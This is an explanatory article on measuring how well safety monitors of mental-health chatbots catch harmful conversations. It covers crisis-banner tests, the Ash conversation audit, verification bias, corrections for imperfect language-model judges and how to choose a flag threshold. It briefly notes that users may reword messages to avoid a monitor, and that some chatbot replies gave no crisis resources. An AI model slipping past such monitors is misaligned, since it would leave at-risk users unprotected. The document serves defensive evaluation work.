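In *SafetyScan*, Suffoletto and Preiksaitis (2025) began with 37 real transcripts from a study in which an AI counsellor talked with young adults about hazardous drinking. Human raters had confirmed that none contained anything concerning. The researchers made 37 positive cases by inserting one concerning statement into a copy of each transcript. Some statements were signs of danger to the client, such as suicidal thoughts, and others were faults by the counsellor, such as discriminatory language.

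SafetyScan, a monitor based on a language model, caught 34 of the 37 altered transcripts and flagged none of the originals. The exact 95% confidence intervals are 78% to 98% for its sensitivity and 0% to 9.5% for its false-alarm rate.

This design controls for everything except the inserted statement, so it is a good test of whether a monitor can find one sentence in a long transcript. But it is a poor imitation of how people disclose distress. In a real conversation, a suicidal user may hint at the subject for some time, and the counsellor will respond to the hints. An inserted statement has no build-up and may be easier to spot because it doesn't fit the surrounding text. The negative cases were also unusually clear, since raters had already found nothing of concern in them.

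### The crisis banner in ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, tested a monitor in a product already in use (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions, can show a "Help is available" banner that links to the 988 crisis line. The researchers wrote seven scenarios about people with suicidal thoughts, each in two versions, one with normal clinical findings such as blood results and one without, making 14 vignettes. They submitted each vignette 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced obstacles to getting care.

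The banner appeared at least once for 4 of the 14 vignettes, and in none of the 160 responses for the other 10.

The paper gives no confidence interval for 4 out of 14. An exact 95% interval runs from 8% to 58%, so the result is compatible with a banner that misses nearly all such cases and with one that appears in more than half of them. That interval treats the 14 vignettes as independent, but they are seven pairs. If we count by scenario instead, the banner appeared for three of seven, and the interval is 10% to 82%. Both intervals also assume that the vignettes are a random sample of what suicidal users write, but the researchers chose them.

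The supplementary tables of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* show that the banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses, or 18%. But 12 of the 14 vignettes produced the same outcome in all 16 responses, so the repeats add little information about other cases. Treating all 224 responses as independent would give an interval of roughly 14% to 24%, which is too narrow.

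In one pair of vignettes, a 27-year-old described suicidal thoughts with a specific method in mind. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 when it also contained normal test results. The danger was the same in both versions, so the extra text probably affected the monitor.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also concluded that the banner appeared more reliably for people at lower risk, those who had not identified a method. The evidence for this is weaker. The banner appeared for one of the six vignettes with an identified method and three of the eight without. If the four appearances had fallen at random among the 14 vignettes, the six with a method would have had one or none about 41% of the time.

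OpenAI told Healthcare Brew that the study did not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically go. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, made a similar objection to the study's main finding, about how urgently ChatGPT Health told patients to seek care. The study's researchers had required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters and not to ask questions. In an asthma case, three other models chose the right letter in 0% to 24% of trials, but recommended emergency care every time when they could answer in their own words.

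Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health or its banner, so their results don't overturn the banner finding. They do show that an artificial format can change a result considerably, and the suicide vignettes used the same format. The banner study also reports no false-alarm rate.

### What changes after the test

A monitor can become outdated, as a medical test can when a virus mutates. Chatbot users can also change their wording because they know about the monitor, whereas patients seldom change how a disease looks because they know about the test. Someone who has seen a crisis banner may avoid the words that seemed to trigger it. Slang changes as well, and a monitor tested before a new euphemism spreads may not recognise it. Only 8.6% of Verily's crisis messages contained slang or masked language, such as "unalive" for suicide. Nelson and colleagues want future datasets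 to keep up with new terms.

Long conversations give a monitor more context, but Szoke points out that they can also make the important sentence harder to detect. ASTRA's longest test conversations had about 60 turns, and all of Verily's test messages stood alone. Nelson and colleagues warn that safety filters fail more often over several turns, so their own results may be too optimistic.

Updates to the chatbot can change a monitor's sensitivity even if the monitor stays the same. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of blatantly harmful replies and 50% of subtle ones. If a chatbot produces 80 blatant and 20 subtle harmful replies a day, the monitor catches 86 of the 100. An update then prevents 70 of the blatant ones. The monitor now catches 19.5 of the remaining 30 on average, so its sensitivity has fallen from 86% to 65%. A company that tracked only sensitivity would think things had got worse,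 but users are better off because the number of missed harmful replies has fallen from 14 to 10.5 a day.

The monitor may also change. ASTRA depends on a particular version of GPT-5, and Szoke cautions that the results may not repeat with another model, or even with the same one. The ChatGPT Health test took place over three days, within a week of the product's launch. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) notes that performance may change as companies update their models. The result of 4 out of 14 therefore describes the product in January 2026 and may not describe it now.

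### What a representative test set would need

Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend evaluating a medical test on data that come from the population it is intended for and were not used to develop it. For a monitor, the closest equivalent is a random sample of conversations from the product, with their full history. Researchers have audited real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot, but most of the tests above used invented conversations.

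When harms are rare, a random sample must be very large to measure how many of them a monitor catches. At a prevalence of 0.05%, finding 100 harmful messages would take a sample of about 200,000. Even then, if the monitor caught 90 of the 100, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from about 82% to 95%. Szoke cites the cost of reviewing so many confidential conversations as a reason to use synthetic ones.

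A cheaper approach is to collect extra examples of the difficult cases and report the results for each type separately. The harmful cases should include explicit, veiled and slang-filled messages. The harmless ones should include fiction about suicide, grief, figures of speech and worries about a friend, as well as recipes and billing. A company can then weight the results by how common each type is among its own users:

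overall sensitivity = sum over all types of (share of harmful cases × sensitivity for that type)

The same formula gives specificity when the weights are shares of the harmless cases. A monitor that catches 98% of explicit messages and 70% of veiled ones has a sensitivity of 95.5% on a test set where 91% of the messages are explicit, but 84% among users who are explicit only half the time. The weights have to come from real conversations, and the calculation assumes that the test examples of each type are about as difficult as the real ones.

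The test also needs repeating after updates, on both the old test set and a fresh sample of conversations. If the monitor does as well as before on the old set but worse on the fresh sample, the likely cause is a change in the users or the chatbot.

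## How can anyone know what a monitor missed?

A reviewer can check a flag by reading the flagged conversation, but finding what a monitor missed requires searching the unflagged conversations. For the hypothetical monitor that screened 10,000 conversations, a reviewer would have to find 10 harmful conversations among 9,415 unflagged ones. The reviewer would also need a way to decide which conversations are harmful.

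### Who decides what counts as a miss

A study of cancer screening can compare the test with a biopsy. Conversational monitors have no equivalent, so the reference standard is usually the judgement of clinicians, who often disagree. OpenAI found that psychiatrists and psychologists agreed 71% to 77% of the time when rating ChatGPT's responses in serious mental-health situations as desirable or undesirable. They were rating the chatbot's behaviour, so agreement about whether a user is at risk could be higher or lower.

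The formula for Cohen's kappa removes the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two clinicians agree on 74% of responses. If each calls half the responses undesirable, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa would be 0.48. If each calls only 20% undesirable, they would agree on 68% by chance, and kappa would be 0.19. OpenAI described the reliability as fair but published only the raw percentages. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of chatbots acting as counsellors, a language model and human experts agreed on whether a dialogue was harmful 78% to 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

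More training for the raters may not solve the problem. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Only about 27% of the variation in ratings reflected real differences between the responses. They disagreed more about responses on suicide than those on ADHD.

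Much of the disagreement was systematic. One psychiatrist gave a high score for "boundaries" only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, and so scored 332 of the 360 responses as 2 out of 5. A second was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to be a therapist. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave a 2 in 96% of cases, and averaging those scores to 3 would match neither standard.

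Rating the quality of a response on a five-point scale is harder than answering a narrow question, and clinicians do better with detailed rules. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations using a 30-item form. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77. A language model using the same form agreed with the clinicians' consensus at 0.81. All the clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company whose researchers ran the study. The result shows that trained people can apply one set of rules consistently, but clinicians elsewhere might prefer different rules.

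When harm is rare, small errors in the reference standard can make a monitor's sensitivity look much lower than it is. If a perfect monitor screens 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful, it flags exactly those 100. Suppose a clinician also labels all 100 correctly but mislabels 1% of the 9,900 harmless conversations as harmful. The clinician would then have labeled 199 conversations as harmful, and the monitor would have flagged only 100 of them. Measured against those labels, the monitor's sensitivity would be about 50%, though its true sensitivity is 100%.

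### When a company's policy defines the harm

OpenAI counts a response as bad if it does not fully comply with the behaviour set out in its own taxonomies, which are detailed guides to sensitive conversations. Outside experts review the definitions, but OpenAI can change them, and it has warned that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones.

People also chose the cut-off for diabetes, but doctors can check it against later outcomes such as eye damage. A policy can be checked that way only if someone follows up the users. Sensitivity measured against a policy therefore shows only how well the monitor applies that policy. Suppose a monitor catches 90 of 120 harmful conversations, for a sensitivity of 75%. The 120 include 20 veiled ones, of which it catches 5. If the company narrows its policy to exclude veiled conversations, the monitor catches 85 of 100. Its sensitivity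 rises to 85% and its misses fall from 30 to 15, although users are no safer.

The image-sharing platform Pinterest measures harmful content in this way. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes its system, which labels each item against the policy in force that day. When specialists check the system's false positives, they typically find borderline material, and a small change in the policy could make many of those labels correct. Anyone who publishes a miss rate should therefore state which version of the policy it was measured against.

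### Verification bias

Companies have good reasons to have people read flagged conversations, but few to have them read the rest. If nobody reads any unflagged conversations, nobody finds a miss, and the monitor's sensitivity appears to be 100%. This is an extreme case of verification bias, which arises when flagged cases are checked against the reference standard more often than unflagged ones.

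Suppose reviewers read all 585 conversations that the invented monitor flagged and a random tenth (942) of those it didn't. They find 90 harmful conversations among the flagged and one among the unflagged. Using only the conversations they read, they would calculate a sensitivity of 90/91, or 99%, and a specificity of 941/1,436, or 66%. The true values are 90% and 95%. The calculated sensitivity is too high and the specificity too low because the reviewers didn't read most of the unflagged conversations, which include most of the harmful ones the monitor missed and most of the harmless ones it correctly left unflagged.

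Begg and Greenes proposed the standard correction, which scales each group back up to its full size. Each unflagged conversation in the sample represents about ten, so one miss in the sample becomes 10 misses overall, and 941 harmless conversations become 9,405. This gives the correct sensitivity, 90/100, and the correct specificity, 9,405/9,900.

Unfortunately, the correction depends heavily on luck when there are few misses to find. If 10 harmful conversations are unflagged and each has a one-in-ten chance of being in the sample, these are the likeliest results:

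| Misses found in the sample | Probability | Estimated total misses | Corrected sensitivity |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 35% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 39% | 10 | 90% |
| 2 | 19% | 20 | 82% |
| 3 | 6% | 30 | 75% |

More than a third of the time, the reviewers would conclude that the monitor misses nothing. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found the same weakness in medical screening. They cite a study that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a cervical cancer test. Only 122 of its 435 participants had the more thorough examination, and none of those 122 was a false negative. One false negative would have reduced the corrected sensitivity to 70%.

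The correction also assumes that whether an unflagged conversation gets read is unrelated to whether it is harmful. Reading the ones that users complained about would break this assumption. If the choice of which to read depends on the results of several tests, statisticians can estimate the harmful share separately for each combination of results, as *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* does for three screening tests. But some combinations may contain very few checked cases.

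A related mistake is to use a weaker reference standard for the unflagged cases. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive test. The researchers assumed the other 74 had no clot if no evidence of one appeared later. Someone evaluating a monitor would make the same mistake by treating an unflagged conversation as harmless because nobody reported a problem. This mistake makes both sensitivity and specificity look better than they are.

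### The audit of 20,000 Ash conversations

The most informative published search for misses in real conversations is *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026). It examines Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which has also helped fund a fifth author's research.

When a user is at risk, the Ash chatbot can give crisis resources such as a helpline number, and a separate classifier can trigger a banner. The researchers counted a failure when a conversation contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm and neither the chatbot nor the banner gave the user crisis resources.

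The researchers took a random sample of 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share data for research, half from September 2025 and half from December. A language-model judge read each conversation four times. If the judge flagged a conversation and the classifier had not, two psychologists read it, and a third settled any disagreement. In September, one flag in four readings was enough to send a conversation to the psychologists. This produced more work than they could sustain, so in December the researchers required three flags.

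| | September | December | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, also flagged by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Read by psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed as suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| No crisis resources given | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The classifier therefore missed 80 confirmed cases, and the chatbot, Ash, gave crisis resources in 77 of them. The three cases where it failed to do so all involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the conversation. In another, Ash got the user to commit to contacting a person but gave no helpline. In the third, Ash calmed the user down without offering resources, though the user had received them a week earlier and received them again three days later.

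These figures also put an upper limit on the share of true cases the classifier caught among the conversations the judge flagged. The psychologists did not read the 456 conversations that both the judge and the classifier had flagged. If all 456 were true cases, the classifier caught 456 of 536 true cases, or 85%. If only half were, it caught 74%.

The three failures produce very different rates depending on the denominator.

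| Denominator | Failure rate | What the rate measures |
|---|---:|---|
| 20,000 conversations sampled | 0.015% | Known failures among all conversations |
| 800 flagged by the judge | 0.38% | Known failures among conversations the judge found suspicious |
| 80 confirmed cases the classifier missed | 3.75% | How often the chatbot also failed when the classifier did |

The 0.015% rate is low mainly because few conversations involve any risk. The 800 are a mixture, because psychologists found no risk in 264 of them and did not read 456. The 3.75% rate has the clearest meaning, but it is based on only three failures, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 10.6%.

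The rate that matters most to users is a fourth one, the share of at-risk conversations where the user got no crisis resources. To estimate it, we need to know how many of the 20,000 conversations involved risk, including any the judge missed. Stamatis and colleagues therefore gave a random sample of 600 of the 20,000 to clinicians who did not know what the judge or the classifier had decided.

The clinicians found six true cases, or 1%. Ash had given crisis resources in all six. The judge had flagged all six in at least three of its four readings, along with five harmless conversations. If 1% of the full 20,000 conversations involved risk, the three known failures would be 1.5% of about 200 such conversations. The estimate is rough because, with only six true cases, the prevalence could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.2%.

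It also assumes that the judge found every failure. The researchers allow for some misses by dividing the three failures by the lowest plausible value of the judge's sensitivity, 54%, which gives about 5.5. But this calculation assumes that the judge is no more likely to miss a failure than any other true case. The judge, the classifier and the chatbot all read the same words, so all three might miss a veiled message. They don't always miss the same messages, though. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and its urgency. The classifier missed a message in this code, but the chatbot understood it and gave crisis resources.

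### The rule of three

No failures in 600 conversations doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. If each conversation has a probability p of containing a failure, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 600 conversations, it gives 3/600, or 0.50%, the upper bound that Stamatis and colleagues report.

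The bound applies to all conversations, most of which involve no risk. A chatbot that never gave crisis resources would fail in only about 1% of Ash's conversations, because the rest don't involve suicidal thoughts or self-harm. An upper bound of 0.50% is therefore compatible with failing about half the people at risk.

The random sample included six at-risk conversations, with no failures among them. The rule of three is too rough for such a small number, but solving the original equation with n = 6 gives an upper bound of 39% on the failure rate. The larger audit is good evidence that the true rate is far lower, but it relies on the judge having found the failures.

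By the same rule, a random sample would have to include about 300 true cases, with none missed, to bound the miss rate at 1% (3/300).

| Upper bound on the miss rate | True cases needed, with no misses | Random conversations at 1% prevalence | Random messages at 0.05% prevalence |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 30 | 3,000 | 60,000 |
| 5% | 60 | 6,000 | 120,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 30,000 | 600,000 |

The last column uses OpenAI's estimate for messages with signs of suicide risk. These numbers are optimistic because they assume the monitor misses nothing in the test. A monitor that truly misses 0.5% of cases would catch all 300 only 22% of the time. With one miss, it would take about 475 true cases to bound the miss rate at 1%, and with two misses about 630.

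### Searching where misses are likely

Reviewers can find more misses for the same effort by reading more of the conversations that scored just below the threshold. To avoid overestimating the number of misses, they then have to weight each conversation by one divided by its chance of selection.

Suppose 415 of the invented monitor's 9,415 unflagged conversations scored fairly high and contain 8 of the 10 misses. The other 9,000 scored low and contain 2. Reviewers read all 415 and a random tenth of the rest, or 1,315 conversations in total. They are certain to find the 8, and each miss they find in the low-scoring group counts as ten because they read only a tenth of that group. The estimate averages 10, the true number of misses. A simple random sample of 1,315 would contain only 1.4 misses on average.

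Pinterest's system works on this principle. It is more likely to select content that many people saw or that another model scored as risky, and Dobi and colleagues correct for this with weights. The system also gives every item some chance of selection, including those with the lowest scores. An audit of a monitor would need to do the same, because a conversation that the monitor badly misunderstood will have a low score. Such misses are still hard to count. In the example, reviewers would have an 81% chance of finding neither of the two low-scoring misses.

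### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

If an auditor knew the total number of harmful conversations, subtracting the ones the monitor caught would give the number it missed. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a way to estimate such a total from an imperfect test. Their method starts with the bottom of the PPV formula, which is the share of cases flagged when the prevalence is p:

flag rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

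Collecting the terms that contain p gives:

flag rate = (1 − specificity) + p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Solving for p gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

p = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The estimator subtracts the flags that would occur if nothing were harmful, then rescales the remainder. It requires the test's sensitivity as an input, so it can't be used to measure that sensitivity. But an auditor could use a second test, such as a language-model judge, to estimate the total number of harmful conversations and then compare it with the number the monitor caught.

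The example of a million messages used a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2%, and the monitor flagged 0.85% of messages. The estimator gives (0.0085 − 0.0080) / 0.982, or 0.05%, which is the true prevalence. Suppose the specificity is really 99.15%. The expected rate of false alarms is then 0.85%, the same as the flag rate, so the estimated prevalence is zero.

| Assumed specificity | Estimated prevalence |
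|---:|---:|
| 98.4% | −0.77% |
| 99.15% | 0.00% |
| 99.2% | 0.05% |
| 99.6% | 0.46% |

The first and last rows use the ends of the 95% confidence interval for the specificity of Verily's filter. So a test with 900 harmless messages can't distinguish a prevalence of zero from a prevalence nine times the true value. An error in sensitivity changes the estimate much less. If sensitivity were 90% instead of 99%, the estimate would rise only from 0.05% to 0.06%.

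Impossible negative estimates also occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) used a language-model judge to check how often four models recommended films missing from a catalogue. Only three human-labelled examples of missing films were available for estimating the judge's specificity or sensitivity to them, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

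The estimator works better when true cases outnumber false alarms. In the Ash audit, the judge flagged 482 of the 20,000 conversations, or 2.4%, in at least three of its four readings. In the random sample of 600, its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity 99.2%. These figures give a prevalence of 1.6%, or about 320 at-risk conversations, so the three known failures would be about 1% of them. The 95% interval for the judge's specificity alone gives a range of about 100 to 420 at-risk conversations, which is wide but excludes zero.

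### Correcting the labels of language-model judges

Language models now do much of the labelling in studies of chatbots because they are cheap and fast. Pinterest's system cut labelling time about 15-fold compared with human review. But the raw share of cases that a model flags usually differs from the true share. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the raw share is too high when the true share is low, and too low when the true share is high. With the error rates of Verily's filter, the raw share is too high whenever the true share is below about 44%.

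Correcting for a model's errors can change an estimate substantially. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used language models to look for signs of vulnerability in 2,977 British police incident logs. The models found evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of the logs. Adjusting for the errors that human reviewers found lowered the estimate to 5.0%, with an interval of 3.7% to 6.5%.

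Lee and colleagues apply the Rogan-Gladen estimator with a confidence interval that includes uncertainty about the judge's own error rates. Running a judge on millions of cases removes almost all the uncertainty in the flag rate, but none of the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity. For a rare harm, the standard error of the estimated prevalence is then roughly:

√[specificity × (1 − specificity) / number of labelled harmless cases] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

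With Verily's figures and 900 harmless messages, this is 0.3 percentage points, six times the prevalence of 0.05%. Reducing it to 0.01 points would take about 820,000 labelled harmless messages. At this prevalence and with these error rates, clinicians could reach the same precision by ignoring the judge and labelling a random sample of about 50,000 messages.

Other estimators make better use of human labels. Prediction-powered inference starts with the judge's flag rate and subtracts the judge's average error on a random sample that people have labelled. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this method has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator in large samples. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its labels are less informative. In the example above, the refined version would need about 47,000 human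 labels, only slightly fewer than an estimate that ignores the judge. A judge with far fewer false alarms would help more.

The Rogan-Gladen estimator's practical advantage is that the labelled set can contain a much larger share of harmful cases than real use does, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. The spectrum effect often makes that assumption false. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which two models answered biology questions and one was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The judge was much better at detecting errors by the less accurate model. When Fiedler used a single set of error rates for both models, the corrected estimate made the better model look 33 points worse, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

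A company could make this mistake when comparing a chatbot before and after an update. If the new version's harmful replies are subtler, the judge will miss more of them, and error rates measured on the old version will make the update look better than it is. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model and making weaker claims if the results differ.

A monitor can flag the right number of cases and still miss many of them. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), the language model Zephyr labelled 43.0% of a set of tweets as hateful, exactly the true share. But it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. The misses and false alarms cancelled out, so an auditor who compared only the totals would have concluded that Zephyr made no errors.

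### A judge that flagged nothing

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated quality check was supposed to fail conversations that went wrong. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the check failed none, but a human reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as problems with the customer's basket or with confirming an order.

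The Rogan-Gladen estimator doesn't work here. When the flag rate is zero, the numerator is specificity minus one, which is zero or negative, so the estimate can't be above zero however many defects there are. If the check can't flag any of these defects, its sensitivity is zero. With a specificity of 100%, the denominator is also zero, and the estimate is zero divided by zero.

The cause was the way the system was connected. A language-model judge read each conversation, and in a later set of 220 it noted a suspected bug in 125. But it could score conversations only on brand voice, personalisation and understanding of the customer's intent. Of the 114 notes about baskets and confirmations, it filed 113 under brand voice. The judge's scores also had no effect on the final pass-or-fail result. A conversation failed only if the chatbot crashed, gave no response or broke one of a few fixed rules.

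The test conversations deliberately included many difficult orders, so the number of defects is a poor guide to how often ordinary customers would encounter them. The human review was imperfect too. When two people independently read 80 other transcripts, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. But neither limitation makes the zero reliable. If a company's suicide monitor flags nothing for a week, there may have been no users at risk, or the monitor's connection may be broken. Sending known harmful test conversations through the live system would help the company tell which.

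## Where should the threshold for a flag be set?

Lowering a monitor's threshold catches more of the harmful cases but raises more false alarms. The best threshold depends on how common the harm is and how bad each kind of error is.

### The ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off between the two errors. It plots sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each possible threshold. A monitor that guesses at random produces a diagonal line, because it flags the same share of harmful and harmless cases. The curve of a good monitor rises steeply from the bottom left corner and passes close to the top left.

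A hypothetical monitor gives harmless messages an average score of 0 and harmful ones an average of 3. Each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity minus false-alarm rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.5 | 30.9% | 0.02% | 0.308 |
| 3.0 | 50.0% | 0.13% | 0.499 |
| 2.5 | 69.1% | 0.62% | 0.685 |
| 2.0 | 84.1% | 2.28% | 0.819 |
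| 1.5 | 93.3% | 6.68% | 0.866 |
| 1.0 | 97.7% | 15.87% | 0.819 |

Researchers often summarise a curve by the area under it, which is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. Here it is 0.98. The area is useful for comparing monitors early in development but doesn't help much in choosing a threshold. It also includes parts of the curve that a company could hardly use, such as the bottom row, where the monitor flags nearly a sixth of all harmless messages.

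### What Youden's index assumes

The last column of the table is Youden's index, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. It is the height of the ROC curve above the diagonal and the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen estimator. A common way to set a threshold in medicine is to pick the one with the highest index. *Cut‐points and gray zones* describes this method for blood tests for Alzheimer's disease.

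For the hypothetical monitor, the method gives a threshold of 1.5. If 0.05% of messages show signs of suicide risk, as OpenAI estimates, the monitor would catch 467 of the 500 harmful messages in every million and wrongly flag about 67,000 harmless ones.

Youden wrote in 1950 that the index treats false positives and false negatives as equally undesirable. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, showed that this is true only when half of all cases are positive. The index values a percentage point of sensitivity and a percentage point of the false-alarm rate equally. But at a prevalence of 0.05%, one point of sensitivity is 5 harmful messages per million, and one point of the false-alarm rate is 9,995 harmless messages. Anyone who maximises the index therefore treats one miss as being as bad as 1,999 false alarms.

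In general, the implied ratio is (1 − prevalence) / prevalence, so it falls to 49 at a prevalence of 2%. Smits doubts that anyone's view of the two errors would change like this between populations. An oncologist wouldn't judge a missed lung cancer differently in men and women just because the disease is more common in men.

Smits accepts that the index can make sense for screening a low-risk population if a positive result leads only to advice to see a doctor. A crisis banner is similar, and a company might decide that offering help to one more person is worth showing 1,999 unnecessary banners. The same ratio would be hard to defend if each flag led to a call to the user's parents.

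### The best threshold for a given cost

The alternative is to choose the costs first. Let the cost of a miss be how much worse things turn out when the monitor fails to flag a harmful case than when it flags it. The cost of a false alarm is the same difference for a harmless case. At prevalence p, the average cost per case is:

p × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

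Lowering the threshold slightly raises both sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. It reduces the average cost as long as:

rise in sensitivity / rise in false-alarm rate > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve, which decreases as the threshold falls. The best threshold is where this slope equals the right side. When harms are rarer or false alarms do more damage, the right side is larger, so the best threshold is higher.

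The rule is easier to apply with counts. The table shows the hypothetical monitor's results on a million messages at a prevalence of 0.05%. The last column compares each threshold with the one above it.

| Threshold | Caught | False alarms | Extra false alarms per extra catch |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.5 | 154 | 233 | 1.5 |
| 3.0 | 250 | 1,349 | 12 |
| 2.5 | 346 | 6,207 | 51 |
| 2.0 | 421 | 22,739 | 221 |
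| 1.5 | 467 | 66,774 | 959 |
| 1.0 | 489 | 158,576 | 4,167 |

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should lower the threshold to 2.5, where each extra catch adds 51 false alarms, but not to 2.0, where each adds 221. If a miss is only 20 times as bad, it should stop at 3.0.

The rule can also be written as a probability. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, a case is worth flagging when its probability of being harmful is above 1 / (1 + k), which decision analysts call the threshold probability. This threshold is about 1% for k = 100 and 50% for k = 1.

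Statistics can't determine k. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* calls the choice of which error matters more a clinical decision, not a statistical one. Smits adds that a rough idea of which error is more important to avoid is enough, but rare harms require a more precise ratio. Almost everyone would agree that missing a suicidal user is worse than showing an unneeded banner, but "worse" could mean 5 times or 5,000 times, and those ratios correspond to opposite ends of the table.

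### Choosing between two monitors

The same reasoning applies to choosing between monitors. On Verily's own test messages, the Verily filter had a sensitivity of 99.0% and a false-alarm rate of 0.8%, while OpenAI's moderation model had a sensitivity of 41.9% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

| Per million messages | Prevalence 2% | Prevalence 0.05% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Caught by A | 19,800 | 495 |
| Caught by B | 8,380 | 210 |
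| False alarms from A | 7,840 | 7,996 |
| False alarms from B | 980 | 1,000 |
| A's extra false alarms per extra catch | 0.6 | 24.5 |

At a prevalence of 2%, A is the better monitor if a miss is at least 0.6 times as bad as a false alarm, and hardly anyone would dispute that it is. At a prevalence of 0.05%, A is better only if a miss is at least about 25 times as bad. That condition still seems easy to meet if a flag triggers a banner, but reasonable people could disagree about whether it is met if a flag alerts someone's parents.

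Neither PPV, which favours B, nor sensitivity, which favours A, includes these costs, so neither can settle the choice.

The figure of 25 is imprecise because it depends on the difference between two small false-alarm rates. Nelson and colleagues observed only 7 false alarms from A and 1 from B among 900 harmless messages, and that difference was not statistically significant. If the true rates were equal, A would be better at any cost ratio. A was clearly more sensitive, with 9 misses compared with 523 for B.

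The answer changes much more on the harder second dataset, where the harmless messages were closer to real crises. There, A's sensitivity was 10 percentage points higher than B's, but its false-alarm rate was also 4 points higher. At a prevalence of 0.05%, A would be better only if a miss was more than about 800 times as bad as a false alarm. This comparison uses just one point on each monitor's ROC curve, and B might do better with a lower threshold.

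### Net benefit and decision curves

Comparing A with B leaves out the option of having no monitor at all. In 2006, Vickers and Elkin introduced a measure called net benefit that puts every option on one scale. It counts the correct flags and subtracts the false alarms, after converting them into the same unit:

net benefit = sensitivity × p − false-alarm rate × (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

Here t is the threshold probability, and t / (1 − t) equals 1 / k. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, 100 false alarms cancel out one correct flag. Flagging nothing always has a net benefit of zero.

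The next table gives the net benefit per million messages at a prevalence of 0.05%.

| A miss is as bad as | Threshold probability | Monitor A | Monitor B | Flag everything |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 false alarm | 50% | −7,501 | −790 | −999,000 |
| 10 false alarms | 9.1% | −305 | 110 | −99,450 |
| 100 false alarms | 1.0% | 415 | 200 | −9,495 |
| 1,000 false alarms | 0.1% | 487 | 209 | −500 |

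In the third row, monitor A makes 495 correct flags and 7,996 false alarms. The false alarms offset 80 of the correct flags, so A is worth as much as a monitor that caught 415 harmful messages and raised no false alarms. In the first row, the best choice is to have no monitor.

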